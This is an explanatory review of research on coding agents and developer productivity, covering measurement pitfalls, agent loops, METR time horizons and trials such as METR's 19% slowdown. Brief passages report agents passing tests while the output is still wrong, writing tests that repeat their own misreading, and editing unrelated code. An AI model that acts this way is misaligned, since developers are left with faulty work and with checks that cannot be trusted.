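# Coding agents and developer productivity: do the gains appear outside controlled studies?

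## How software is produced and how its speed is measured

Coding agents are AI tools that carry out programming tasks by reading a project's files, editing them, running commands and returning a finished change. Researchers disagree about how much they help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that Microsoft engineers who took up agents in early 2026 completed roughly 24% more code changes than they would have otherwise. These findings can both be true, because the tools were about a year apart and the first study timed tasks while the second counted finished changes.

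### From a request to a release

Suppose customers of an online shop want a button that downloads a receipt. Someone at the shop records the request as an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and wanted features, and a developer takes it on. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a folder that holds all the project's files and their earlier versions. Many teams keep their repositories on GitHub, a website for storing code and working on it together. The routine recommended in GitHub's documentation is a fair guide to what happens next, though teams vary it considerably.

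The developer starts by making a branch, a copy of the project that she can change without affecting the main one. There she writes lines of code, the instructions that build the receipt and place the button. Every so often she saves a commit, a bundle of related edits with a short description such as "add receipt layout". Git, the program that keeps the project's history, records who made each commit and when. A developer can later undo one commit without losing the rest.

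When the button works on her own machine, she opens a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code that shows her colleagues exactly which lines she wants to add or remove. Automated tests then run. These are small programs that run the code and check the result; one might order three items and confirm that the receipt shows the correct total. GitHub's glossary defines continuous integration as running such tests whenever somebody commits a change. Meanwhile, a colleague reviews the pull request by reading the new code, perhaps trying it, and asking for corrections. How thorough the review is depends on the project. Becker and colleagues note that in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, some contributors review in depth while others merge with no review.

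Once the reviewer approves, the developer merges the pull request, which adds her code to the main branch. Customers don't see the new button until the team makes a release, which means packaging the current code and putting it on the live system, a step called deployment. Some teams deploy within minutes of a merge and others wait for weeks, so a release may contain a single merged pull request or several hundred. If the new button breaks the checkout page, the team restores the old version or rushes out a fix.

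Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe software production as a hierarchy that runs from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases, with each level built from the one below. Each level also requires its own design, coordination or checking. A tool that doubles the number of lines therefore need not double output at any higher level, and researchers can't learn much about releases by counting commits.

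### What the usual measures count

Time per task is the measure closest to the everyday meaning of "faster". Becker and colleagues express it as a change in average completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

If a typical task takes 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, the change in completion time is −25%. The developers listed their tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so nobody could improve the result by writing longer code or splitting a task afterwards.

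A percentage change in time is easy to confuse with a percentage change in output. If tasks take 19% longer, developers finish about 16% fewer of them in the same working hours. If developers complete 24% more pull requests in the same hours, each one takes about 19% less time, assuming the pull requests are the same size as before, which is a big assumption.

To measure speed by timing tasks, researchers must also assume that a developer does one thing at a time. Suppose an agent takes 70 minutes to do a job that a person would finish in 60, but the developer runs two agents at once. Each task takes longer, yet the developer completes two every 70 minutes instead of one every 60, which raises output by about 70%. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the early-2025 trial, reports that some participants in its follow-up study had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because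 they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

Lines of code and commits are easier to collect, since Git records them anyway. But lines are a poor measure of work done, because the same feature may take 50 lines or 200, and the longer version is often worse. In the METR trial, developers produced 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, even though those tasks took them longer. The number of commits depends on habit, since one programmer may commit every ten minutes and another once a day.

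Commit counts also vary so much between people that the method of averaging matters. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their individual gains of 100% and 10% average 55%, but their combined commits rise 11%, from 101 to 112. A reader who sees only "commits rose by 55%" could easily mistake the average individual gain for the growth in total output.

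Company studies usually measure merged pull requests per developer per day or week, often under the name throughput. Merged pull requests have a clear advantage over commits because, in most companies, somebody has looked at the change and accepted it. However, a pull request has no fixed size. Suppose the receipt button needs 120 lines and six hours of work. The developer can submit it all as one pull request, or she can submit the receipt layout, the button and the tests separately and merge three. Splitting the work this way triples her count for the same code and the same hours.

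A developer who splits her work into smaller pull requests isn't necessarily trying to inflate her count. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how organisations deliver software, advises teams in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* to make each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to understand and easier to recover from when they fail. If a team took this advice in the same month as it bought coding agents, its count would jump for two reasons, and nobody could separate them using the count alone. Murphy-Hill and colleagues concede that merged pull requests "reward small, frequent PRs". METR paid its participants by the hour because of the same problem, since a bonus for each finished task might have led them to split their work.

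The standard measures of how changes get from a commit to users come from DORA. Change lead time is the time from committing a change to running it on the live system. Deployment frequency is how often the team deploys. Change fail rate is the share of deployments that the team must immediately reverse or fix. DORA also tracks how long a team takes to recover from a failed deployment. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that since 2024 DORA has also tracked the share of deployments that are unplanned repair work. DORA groups lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time under "throughput", which is easily confused with the pull-request counts of the same name. "Delivery speed" is a clearer term for how quickly and how often working changes reach users, and "instability" for how often those changes go wrong.

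Lead time is measured from the commit, so it misses any time a coding agent saves before then. An agent might cut the writing of the receipt button from two days to half a day. If the developer commits at the end and the change then waits five days for review and the next release, lead time is five days with or without the agent. If agents produce so many pull requests that reviewers fall behind, lead time will get longer even though code is written faster.

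Deployment frequency has the same weakness as the pull-request count, because a team can raise it by deploying the same work in smaller portions. Change fail rate is the ratio of failures to deployments, so it changes when either number changes. A team with 2 failures in 20 deployments has a rate of 10%. If it later has 3 failures in 60 deployments, the rate has halved to 5%, even though its customers have experienced one more failure. The rate also excludes faults that nobody hurries to repair.

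These figures also don't identify a cause. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) points out that a low deployment frequency may come from ageing code, bureaucracy or burnout, and the number looks the same in each case. Harvey also warns that once managers demand a certain figure, people find ways to produce it. This problem, which economists call Goodhart's law, applies to every measure here. For example, a company that announces a goal for merged pull requests makes its pull-request data harder to interpret.

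### Where the evidence comes from

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the tool. METR randomized tasks, so each developer worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Random assignment prevents anyone's enthusiasm, skill or workload from steering the AI towards easier jobs. Any difference in the results then comes from either the tool or luck, and researchers can estimate how much luck might account for. They usually report this as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. METR's interval for the 19% slowdown runs from +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with anything from a slowdown too slight to notice to one twice the headline figure.

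A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those outside it. METR encountered this problem in its follow-up trial, where 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Recruiting more participants of the same kind would have narrowed the interval without removing the distortion. A trial can therefore establish how a tool affected the tasks included in it for the people who agreed to take part, but extending the result to anyone else requires further argument.

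Most evidence from companies involves no random assignment. Engineers choose whether to use an agent, and the keen or busy ones tend to adopt first. If adopters merge more code than their colleagues, some of the gap probably existed before they started using agents.

A before-and-after study avoids this problem by comparing each developer with her own past, but seasonal changes can distort the result. If a team merges 40 pull requests in December and 52 in January, the holidays are the most likely explanation for the 30% increase. Seasonal changes can also hide a gain, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues raise this objection to two earlier studies that found no change after developers adopted AI.

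Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. The researcher follows adopters and non-adopters over the same period and subtracts one group's change from the other's. With invented figures for merged pull requests per developer per month:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Non-adopters | 8 | 10 | +2 |

The adopters gained five pull requests and the non-adopters gained two, so the estimated effect of the tool is three. The groups can start from different levels, as they do here, so a constant difference in skill doesn't bias the estimate. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is called the parallel trends assumption. The result also depends on whether that change is measured in pull requests or percentages. The adopters rose by 50% and the non-adopters by 25%, so in percentages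 the estimated effect is 25% of the adopters' starting level, or 2.5 pull requests.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool, so researchers look for signs that the assumption fails. Demirer and colleagues worried that developers pick up a new tool just as a busy spell begins, in which case their output would have risen anyway. They therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because people who appear to be non-adopters today may be using AI without leaving any public trace. They checked that the two groups had moved together in the weeks before adoption. They also ran the same analysis on two coding tools that don't involve AI. If busy spells had been driving the results, these tools would have appeared to raise output too, but the effects were very small. Such checks make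 the assumption more believable, but they don't replace random assignment, because something that affects only the adopters, such as a product launch in their division, may still bias the results.

Surveys are the cheapest and most common source. Researchers have little choice but to ask developers whether they trust a tool, what they use it for or whether they enjoy their work more. Surveys are less reliable for measuring speed. Developers in the METR trial believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had lengthened it. DORA's yearly findings on AI and delivery come mainly from a survey, with nearly 5,000 respondents in 2025, although DORA itself warns that faulty memory and the wish to give a respectable answer can distort responses. An effect on "delivery throughput" in those findings therefore reflects what people report about their teams. Company logs avoid that problem,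 but tools record events in different ways, the records can contain errors, and an analyst still has to decide what a merged pull request is worth.

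## What coding agents do that chat assistants do not

A week after the shop's receipt button goes live, a customer complains that her receipt shows the full price, although she paid less with a discount code. Three kinds of AI tool can help the developer with this bug. Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code as the developer types. A chat assistant answers questions and writes snippets for the developer to copy. A coding agent works directly on the project and can do most of the steps between the complaint and the pull request.

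### One bug, three tools

With autocomplete, the developer has to find the bug herself. She places a test order with a discount code, searches the repository and finds that the receipt code adds up the item prices instead of using the total from the checkout. She opens the file and starts typing a correction, and the tool suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines. Then she runs the tests, reads any errors and submits the change. Demirer and colleagues write that GitHub Copilot worked this way when it launched in June 2022. Autocomplete reduces typing, but only by a little for this bug, since the fix may be three lines long.

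A chat assistant can also help with the diagnosis. The developer pastes in the receipt code and describes the complaint, and the assistant replies with an explanation and a corrected version, which she copies into the file. When she runs the tests, one fails because the confirmation email uses the same code. She pastes the error message into the chat, gets another version and tries again. The assistant may come up with the solution, but she has to find the relevant code and copy every result back and forth. Some of this copying became unnecessary in September 2023, when Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, gave their chat assistants direct access to the project's code.

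An agent also runs commands and uses the results. It consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which METR calls a scaffold. The model only produces text. When that text contains a command, such as a search for the word "discount", the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then produces another command, and so on until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or text. For the receipt bug, the loop might go like this:

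1. **Request.** The developer writes that receipts ignore discount codes, that they should show the amount the customer paid, and that she wants a test for it.
2. **Search.** The agent searches the repository for "receipt" and "discount" and reads the files that match.
3. **Plan.** It lists the changes it will make: take the total from the checkout, adjust the email that uses the same code, add a test. The developer may ask to approve this list first.
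4. **Edit.** It changes the receipt file, the email file and the test file.
5. **Test.** It runs the project's tests.
6. **Read the errors.** One test fails, because the email now shows 1999 where it should show 19.99.
7. **Revise.** It corrects the email and runs the tests again, repeating this until they pass.
8. **Submit.** It opens a pull request with a description of the change, or leaves the edits for the developer to submit.

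The table shows who does each step with each tool.

| Step | Autocomplete | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant code | Developer | Developer, usually | Agent |
| Plan the fix | Developer | Developer and assistant | Agent, sometimes with the developer's approval |
| Write the code | Developer and tool | Assistant writes, developer copies and adapts | Agent |
| Run the tests | Developer | Developer | Agent |
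| Read errors and revise | Developer | Developer passes on the errors, assistant proposes changes | Agent |
| Open the pull request | Developer | Developer | Developer or agent |
| Review and merge | Developer's colleagues | Developer's colleagues | Developer and colleagues |

The loop depends heavily on the tests, because their error messages let the agent correct its mistakes without help. If no test covers discounts, the agent can finish with every test passing and the receipt still wrong. It can also write a new test that repeats its own misreading of the request. Tests also can't resolve decisions that nobody at the shop has made, such as whether the discount should appear on a separate line.

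### Watching the agent or leaving it alone

A synchronous agent works while the developer watches and steers it. Demirer and colleagues date these agents to early 2025. The developer types her request in the code editor or a command-line window, follows the edits as they appear, and approves or rejects them. If the agent starts rewriting the checkout code when only the receipt is broken, she can stop it within seconds.

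An asynchronous agent takes a whole task and returns a proposed code change. GitHub added one to Copilot in May 2025. The developer assigns it an issue, and the agent starts a virtual machine, in effect a temporary computer in a data centre, where it edits the code, runs the tests and adds its commits to a draft pull request. It notifies the developer when it has finished, and she can then merge the change or ask for revisions. She doesn't have to watch it work, but if it misread the request early on, she may not find out until the end.

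These labels apply to ways of working more than to products. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both work either way. A developer might steer Codex through a delicate change and hand it a whole feature later the same day. She might also start a session intending to watch, then stop watching because it is going well.

Supervised and unsupervised use are hard to compare because repository records don't show whether anybody was watching the agent. Demirer and colleagues give Claude Code running on the developer's own machine as their example of a synchronous agent, and Codex running remotely as their example of an asynchronous one. By that definition, someone who starts Claude Code on her laptop and goes to lunch would probably count as a synchronous user. Comparing the two kinds of agent is therefore only a rough way to compare close supervision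 with none.

### From typing to supervising

Developers who use an agent spend less of their time writing code. Instead they specify what they want, wait, monitor progress and review the result. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Work Behind Delegation* by watching 19 experienced developers over video calls. Each developer brought a task from a real project and worked on it for about 40 minutes with their usual agent, thinking aloud. The tasks included fixing order bugs in a trading system and moving a blog to a different database. Afterwards the developers drew diagrams of how they supervised the agent.

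Park and colleagues compared the diagrams with automation researcher Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They found seven stages in the developers' work: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix the code by hand, and update reusable instructions for next time. Sheridan's operator taught the machine before it started, but Park and colleagues place teaching after review, which makes sense for a tool that can start from a loose request and take corrections later. Developers therefore do some of the work of specifying a task at the end, when they see what they forgot to say.

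The researchers then used these stages to analyse developers' discussions on Reddit. They found that developers struggled to keep the agent's behaviour in line with their intentions, to hold it to a higher standard than just completing the task, and to keep understanding its work. Developers coped by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervision, and saving guidance they kept repeating.

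The study is good evidence that these activities exist, but it can't show how much time they take. All participants already used agents regularly, and the researchers introduced Sheridan's stages before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced what people drew. A 40-minute task with a clear goal is also easier to supervise than a vague one that runs for a week.

Some participants in another small study had trouble keeping up with the agent's work. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, asked ten experienced developers to add features to an unfamiliar web application with GitHub Copilot, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. The researchers coded 380 of the developers' prompts, recorded how they spent their time on screen, ran automated tests on the results and asked them to explain their code. Eight of the ten did about as well at explaining their code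 as they did on the tests. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and one passed few but explained the code well.

Qiao and colleagues also sorted the developers into four groups by performance and understanding. The groups whose prompts most often told the agent to verify its changes did the least testing of their own. With ten people in four groups, this could easily be chance, and the researchers don't claim it holds more widely. Still, it suggests why a developer's prompts are a poor record of how closely she supervises the agent. She may ask it to "make sure this works" without ever checking the result herself.

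When a developer supervises an agent, the time a task takes and the attention it needs from her are also no longer nearly the same. Suppose the receipt fix would take an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing the request, the agent runs for 20, and she spends 15 reviewing and correcting the result. The task takes 45 minutes from start to finish but needs only 25 minutes of her attention. The value of the other 20 minutes depends on what she does with them.

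### Several agents at once

A developer can start another agent while the first one works. This is the biggest difference between agents and earlier tools, since a person can't type into two files at once and a chat assistant needs someone to run its code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at a time. Using the same data, the newsletter The Rundown AI reports that agents across OpenAI's research operation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday a person put in.

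That figure measures running time, not output. An agent that runs for six hours without making progress adds as much to it as one that spends six hours on a useful feature. OpenAI's researchers also have access to an unusually large amount of computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest spending at up to $23,000 a day.

Even with unlimited computing, the developer's attention limits how many tasks she can finish. In the example above, each task needs 25 minutes of her attention. If she waits for a single agent, she finishes a task every 45 minutes, or about 1.3 an hour. If she always has something else to specify or review, she finishes one every 25 minutes, or 2.4 an hour. Two agents are enough to reach that rate, and a third would only add to the changes waiting for her review. I have assumed that she can switch between tasks without losing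 her place.

To go faster, she has to reduce the 25 minutes, and the coping strategies Park and colleagues found are mostly ways to do that. Saved instructions shorten the request, and a second agent that checks the first may shorten the review. She can also review less carefully, which is quicker but riskier.

Agents also change which tasks people attempt. Most projects have small problems that nobody fixes, such as a misaligned column on the staff page, a confusing error message, or a report that somebody compiles by hand each Friday. A developer may reasonably leave the report alone for years if automating it would take an afternoon. If an agent reduces that to a short request and ten minutes of review, she may as well try. This doesn't speed up the work she had already planned, and may delay it, but her team gets something it would otherwise have gone without.

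Some of these tasks never reached a developer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that staff in non-technical jobs regularly use Codex for automation, debugging and reorganising data, and that Codex has let employees do work outside their job descriptions. This could spare developers many small requests, but it could also send them a lot of code from people who can't judge its quality.

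### How many people use agents, and for what

Use of agents grew quickly in 2026, although the most detailed figures come from a single vendor. Active users of Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of the year, according to a summary of OpenAI's research by the AI education company SmarterX. Growth was fastest outside software development. OpenAI reports that since August 2025 the number of users who aren't developers has risen 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold among organisations. Multiples this large usually mean the starting number was small. Inside OpenAI, where many people had access early, the increase was 12-fold.

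People also give Codex bigger tasks than before. In May 2026, more than 70% of users asked it to do at least one task that OpenAI estimates would take a person over an hour. SmarterX reports that the share of individual users who had delegated a task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of the year. These figures are based on requests, so they don't measure how many tasks Codex completed or whether anyone used the results.

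Only a minority of users run agents in parallel. SmarterX reports that in any one week more than a tenth of users have at least three Codex agents working at once, and that about a quarter use saved instructions for complicated jobs. Most users therefore don't work like OpenAI's own staff. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produces 99.8% of the tokens, or short chunks of text, that OpenAI employees get from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Counting tokens exaggerates the contrast, because an agent working through a long task can produce far more text than a person would read in a chat.

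These data don't show what share of all developers use agents, since everyone in them had already chosen Codex. In public repositories, which give a partial view of the competition, Demirer and colleagues report that several rival asynchronous agents, including Cursor's, Google's Jules and Devin, together produce less than 10% of asynchronous agent activity. Their study therefore concentrates on Copilot and Codex.

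### What agents can do on test tasks, and at work

The best measurements of what agents can do come from METR. Its researchers give agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long skilled people need for the same ones. They then estimate each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

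Agents are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff found useful. But Kinniment and colleagues report progress on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

A horizon of 27 hours means that an agent has even odds of finishing a task that would take a developer about three days, so a company can't count on getting the work back finished. The receipt fix described earlier takes a developer an hour by hand, or 25 minutes of attention with an agent. If the agent fails half the time and the developer then does the job herself, the average time is 25 minutes plus half of 60, or 55 minutes, which saves her only five. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the average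 falls to 37 minutes. This calculation may slightly understate the savings, because a failed attempt can leave something useful behind, but it shows why reliability can matter more than the longest task an agent has ever completed.

Retrying a failed task helps less than one might expect, because an agent can fail the same task every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who learns which tasks the agent always fails can avoid delegating them and would do much better than the average in my example, but she has to learn this for her own project.

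Her project also differs from METR's tasks in ways that METR describes. The test tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times were skilled but new to each task. A developer who has worked on the shop's code for five years would often need much less time, so a "27-hour" task may be far shorter for her. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring, which can pass code that a reviewer would reject.

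The exact number of hours is uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as different people's times vary. The claim of rapid improvement is therefore more reliable than any particular figure.

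Results from ordinary work are much lower. Udinmwen reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. On that evidence, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a few hours, rather than 27 hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability and calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

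Naam concludes that influential forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. I think the gap supports a weaker conclusion, because he converts scores on a separate capability index into METR's hours, and an hour of work for an insider isn't the same as an hour for a newcomer. But the internal figures are more relevant for anyone deciding how much of a real project to delegate. Hong (2026) also reports sobering results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* She tested six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from the research organisation's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

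METR's tasks also end when the agent submits its answer. At the shop, the receipt fix must then wait for a colleague's review and the next release, and a time horizon doesn't include either wait.

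## What controlled trials have found

The first trials of AI coding tools tested autocomplete, before coding agents were on sale. The most widely cited is *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave a randomly chosen group GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot finished in 55.8% less time. Borg, Hewett and colleagues point out in *Echoes of AI* (2025) that the figure became popular in marketing although no peer-reviewed venue had published it.

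The task suited the tool unusually well. Becker and colleagues note that participants could see the automatic tests their server had to pass, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Participants also started from scratch, so they had no existing code to understand. Less experienced participants gained more, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

Other trials from this period also found time savings, though usually smaller ones. Borg and colleagues review a trial at ANZ Bank, where engineers finished Python exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot, and one at Google, where 96 developers finished a realistic C++ task 21% faster with a set of AI features. The Google result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for skill and familiarity with the task. The engineers who benefited at ANZ were mainly those who were weak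 in Python, while at Google they were the more senior developers.

### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work instead of a set task. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers first and to the rest later. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, so the true gain could be small or very large.

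The estimate is imprecise despite the sample of nearly 5,000 people. One reason is that pull requests are rare and their number varies widely, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. Developers completed at least one in 37% of the weeks recorded at Microsoft, 34% at the manufacturer and 13% at Accenture, while the highest count for one person in one week was 892.

The companies also created less contrast between their groups than the headcount suggests:

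- **Microsoft** invited about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022, but only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February raised this to 42.5%, and the experiment ended about two months later, because the control group was asking for Copilot too.
- **Accenture** had only 320 developers in its experiment, and about 60% of those invited took up the tool.
- **The manufacturer** had the largest group, 3,054 developers, but everyone had access within six weeks.

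Researchers correct for low uptake by dividing the difference in output between the invited and uninvited groups by the difference in the share who used the tool. The lower the uptake, the more this division magnifies random variation in output. Suppose invited developers complete 8% more pull requests than uninvited ones, and the share using Copilot is 40 percentage points higher. The estimated effect on users is then 8% ÷ 0.4, or 20%. If chance moves the 8% to 4% or 12%, the estimate moves to 10% or 30%.

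The other measures are inconclusive. Commits rose by 13.55%, which could easily be due to chance. Developers compiled their code 38.38% more often, which could reflect more work or more attempts to make suggested code run. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also warns that results vary between the three experiments. At Microsoft, the only company with data on seniority, recent hires and junior staff clearly completed more work, but there was no clear increase among longer-serving and senior developers.

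### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR tested the kind of developer for whom Cui and colleagues found no clear gain. It recruited 16 people who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on corrections after review.

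Most developers in the trial used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat in 48%, so the trial tested both. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) adds that this agent had limited abilities and that developers steered it rather than letting it work alone.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but this overstates the effect, because the coin flips had by chance given them slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

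log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty. The coefficient β measures the difference in time between tasks with and without AI that had the same forecast, and exp(β) − 1 converts it to a percentage. β was about 0.17, which gives the main result that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval +2% to +39%).

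The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. Even after the slowdown, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20%. They could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they couldn't tell that AI had made the tasks longer. Developers have little to correct this impression because they don't do the same task both with and without AI.

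### Why the tools may have slowed developers down

Becker and colleagues investigated 20 possible causes using recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found some evidence for five but describe the analysis as speculative because each comparison uses only part of a small sample.

Over-optimism is the simplest of the five explanations. Developers could have avoided any slowdown by working without AI, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping.

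The slowdown was greater on tasks where developers rated themselves expert or needed little documentation. One developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). Another, who maintained a specialised part of the code, saw no way for the agent to do better.

The size of the projects probably limited the AI as well, though the evidence is mostly developers' comments. Some said the agent edited unrelated parts of a file or introduced as many errors as it fixed. A related problem was that the agent lacked maintainers' unwritten knowledge of the code. For example, it might tidy up an odd-looking line that a maintainer knows keeps an old version working.

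The evidence for low reliability is more concrete. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of developers often had to make major changes to its code. In the labelled recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. On a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 15 minutes, not counting the time spent writing prompts. AI therefore had to save at least that much time elsewhere to break even.

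One participant's work illustrates several of these causes. He is the sole active maintainer of jsdom, a project of over a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI, mostly using Cursor's agent. When he asked it to write a large batch of tests, it ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug report it covers. He refined his instructions until the agent produced three or four good tests in a row, but sooner or later it went wrong and he had to restart the session. He had forecast an hour for this job, and it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. It might have taken longer by hand, and one of his tasks without AI also overran, taking 90 minutes instead of 60. He found repetitive work more engaging with the agent but doubts that it was faster.

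Nine of the 20 explanations remain open. A common objection to the trial is that the developers lacked experience with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. But those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and results did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI, which weakly suggests that practice helps. Some participants overused AI because they were in a study, though their results did not clearly differ from the others'. Long waits for output bothered only some developers. More elaborate methods, such as generating many solutions and selecting the best, might have made the AI more reliable, but hardly anybody used them.

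The choice of tasks could have distorted the result in either direction. METR asked developers to split any task longer than two hours, so the tasks were smaller than usual. Smaller, clearer tasks are easier for both AI and experts. Developers might have done more than a task required when AI made extras easy to add, but those who reported doing this were slowed down less than the others. Developers also chose the order of their tasks and could have left the AI ones until they were tired, although nobody reported doing so.

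Developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024), a trial at a large software company, found that regular use led developers to rate AI tools as more useful and enjoyable but did not change their trust in the code. The remaining possibility is that first drafts were poorer with AI. Developers spent 15 minutes on corrections after review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they had not, but this difference could be due to chance.

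Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain the result. Only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed showed a developer using it. Developers who finished all their tasks were 21% slower with AI, which suggests that abandoned tasks did not cause the slowdown. The result was much the same with times taken from the recordings instead of reported times, and with other statistical methods. Most developers used models that were among the best available.

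Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with AI saving developers a lot of time on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. They don't claim that their participants represent most developers or that AI fails to help in other occupations, and they leave open whether people could get more out of the same tools or whether later tools would speed up the developers they studied. In a preliminary test, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the study's projects without help, but left out tests and documentation.

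Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about the effect of the far more capable agents of late 2026. METR repeated the trial with late-2025 tools but does not trust the resulting estimate.

### Trials of agents

Published trials in which an agent is the main tool are small, and most of their participants are students. For *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues gave programming problems in April and May 2025 to 20 students who regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent. Each student worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, an open-source agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in random order. The problems included fixing bugs in large public projects and analysing data from the web.

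The students solved 60% of the problems correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of their time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. However, the researchers counted the whole Copilot session but left out the time when the agent was working. With that time included, the agent took 27.9 minutes, so students saved time only if they had something else to do while it ran. The comparison of times is also uncertain because it covers only correct solutions, and Copilot users produced about five. Three of the four researchers had ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

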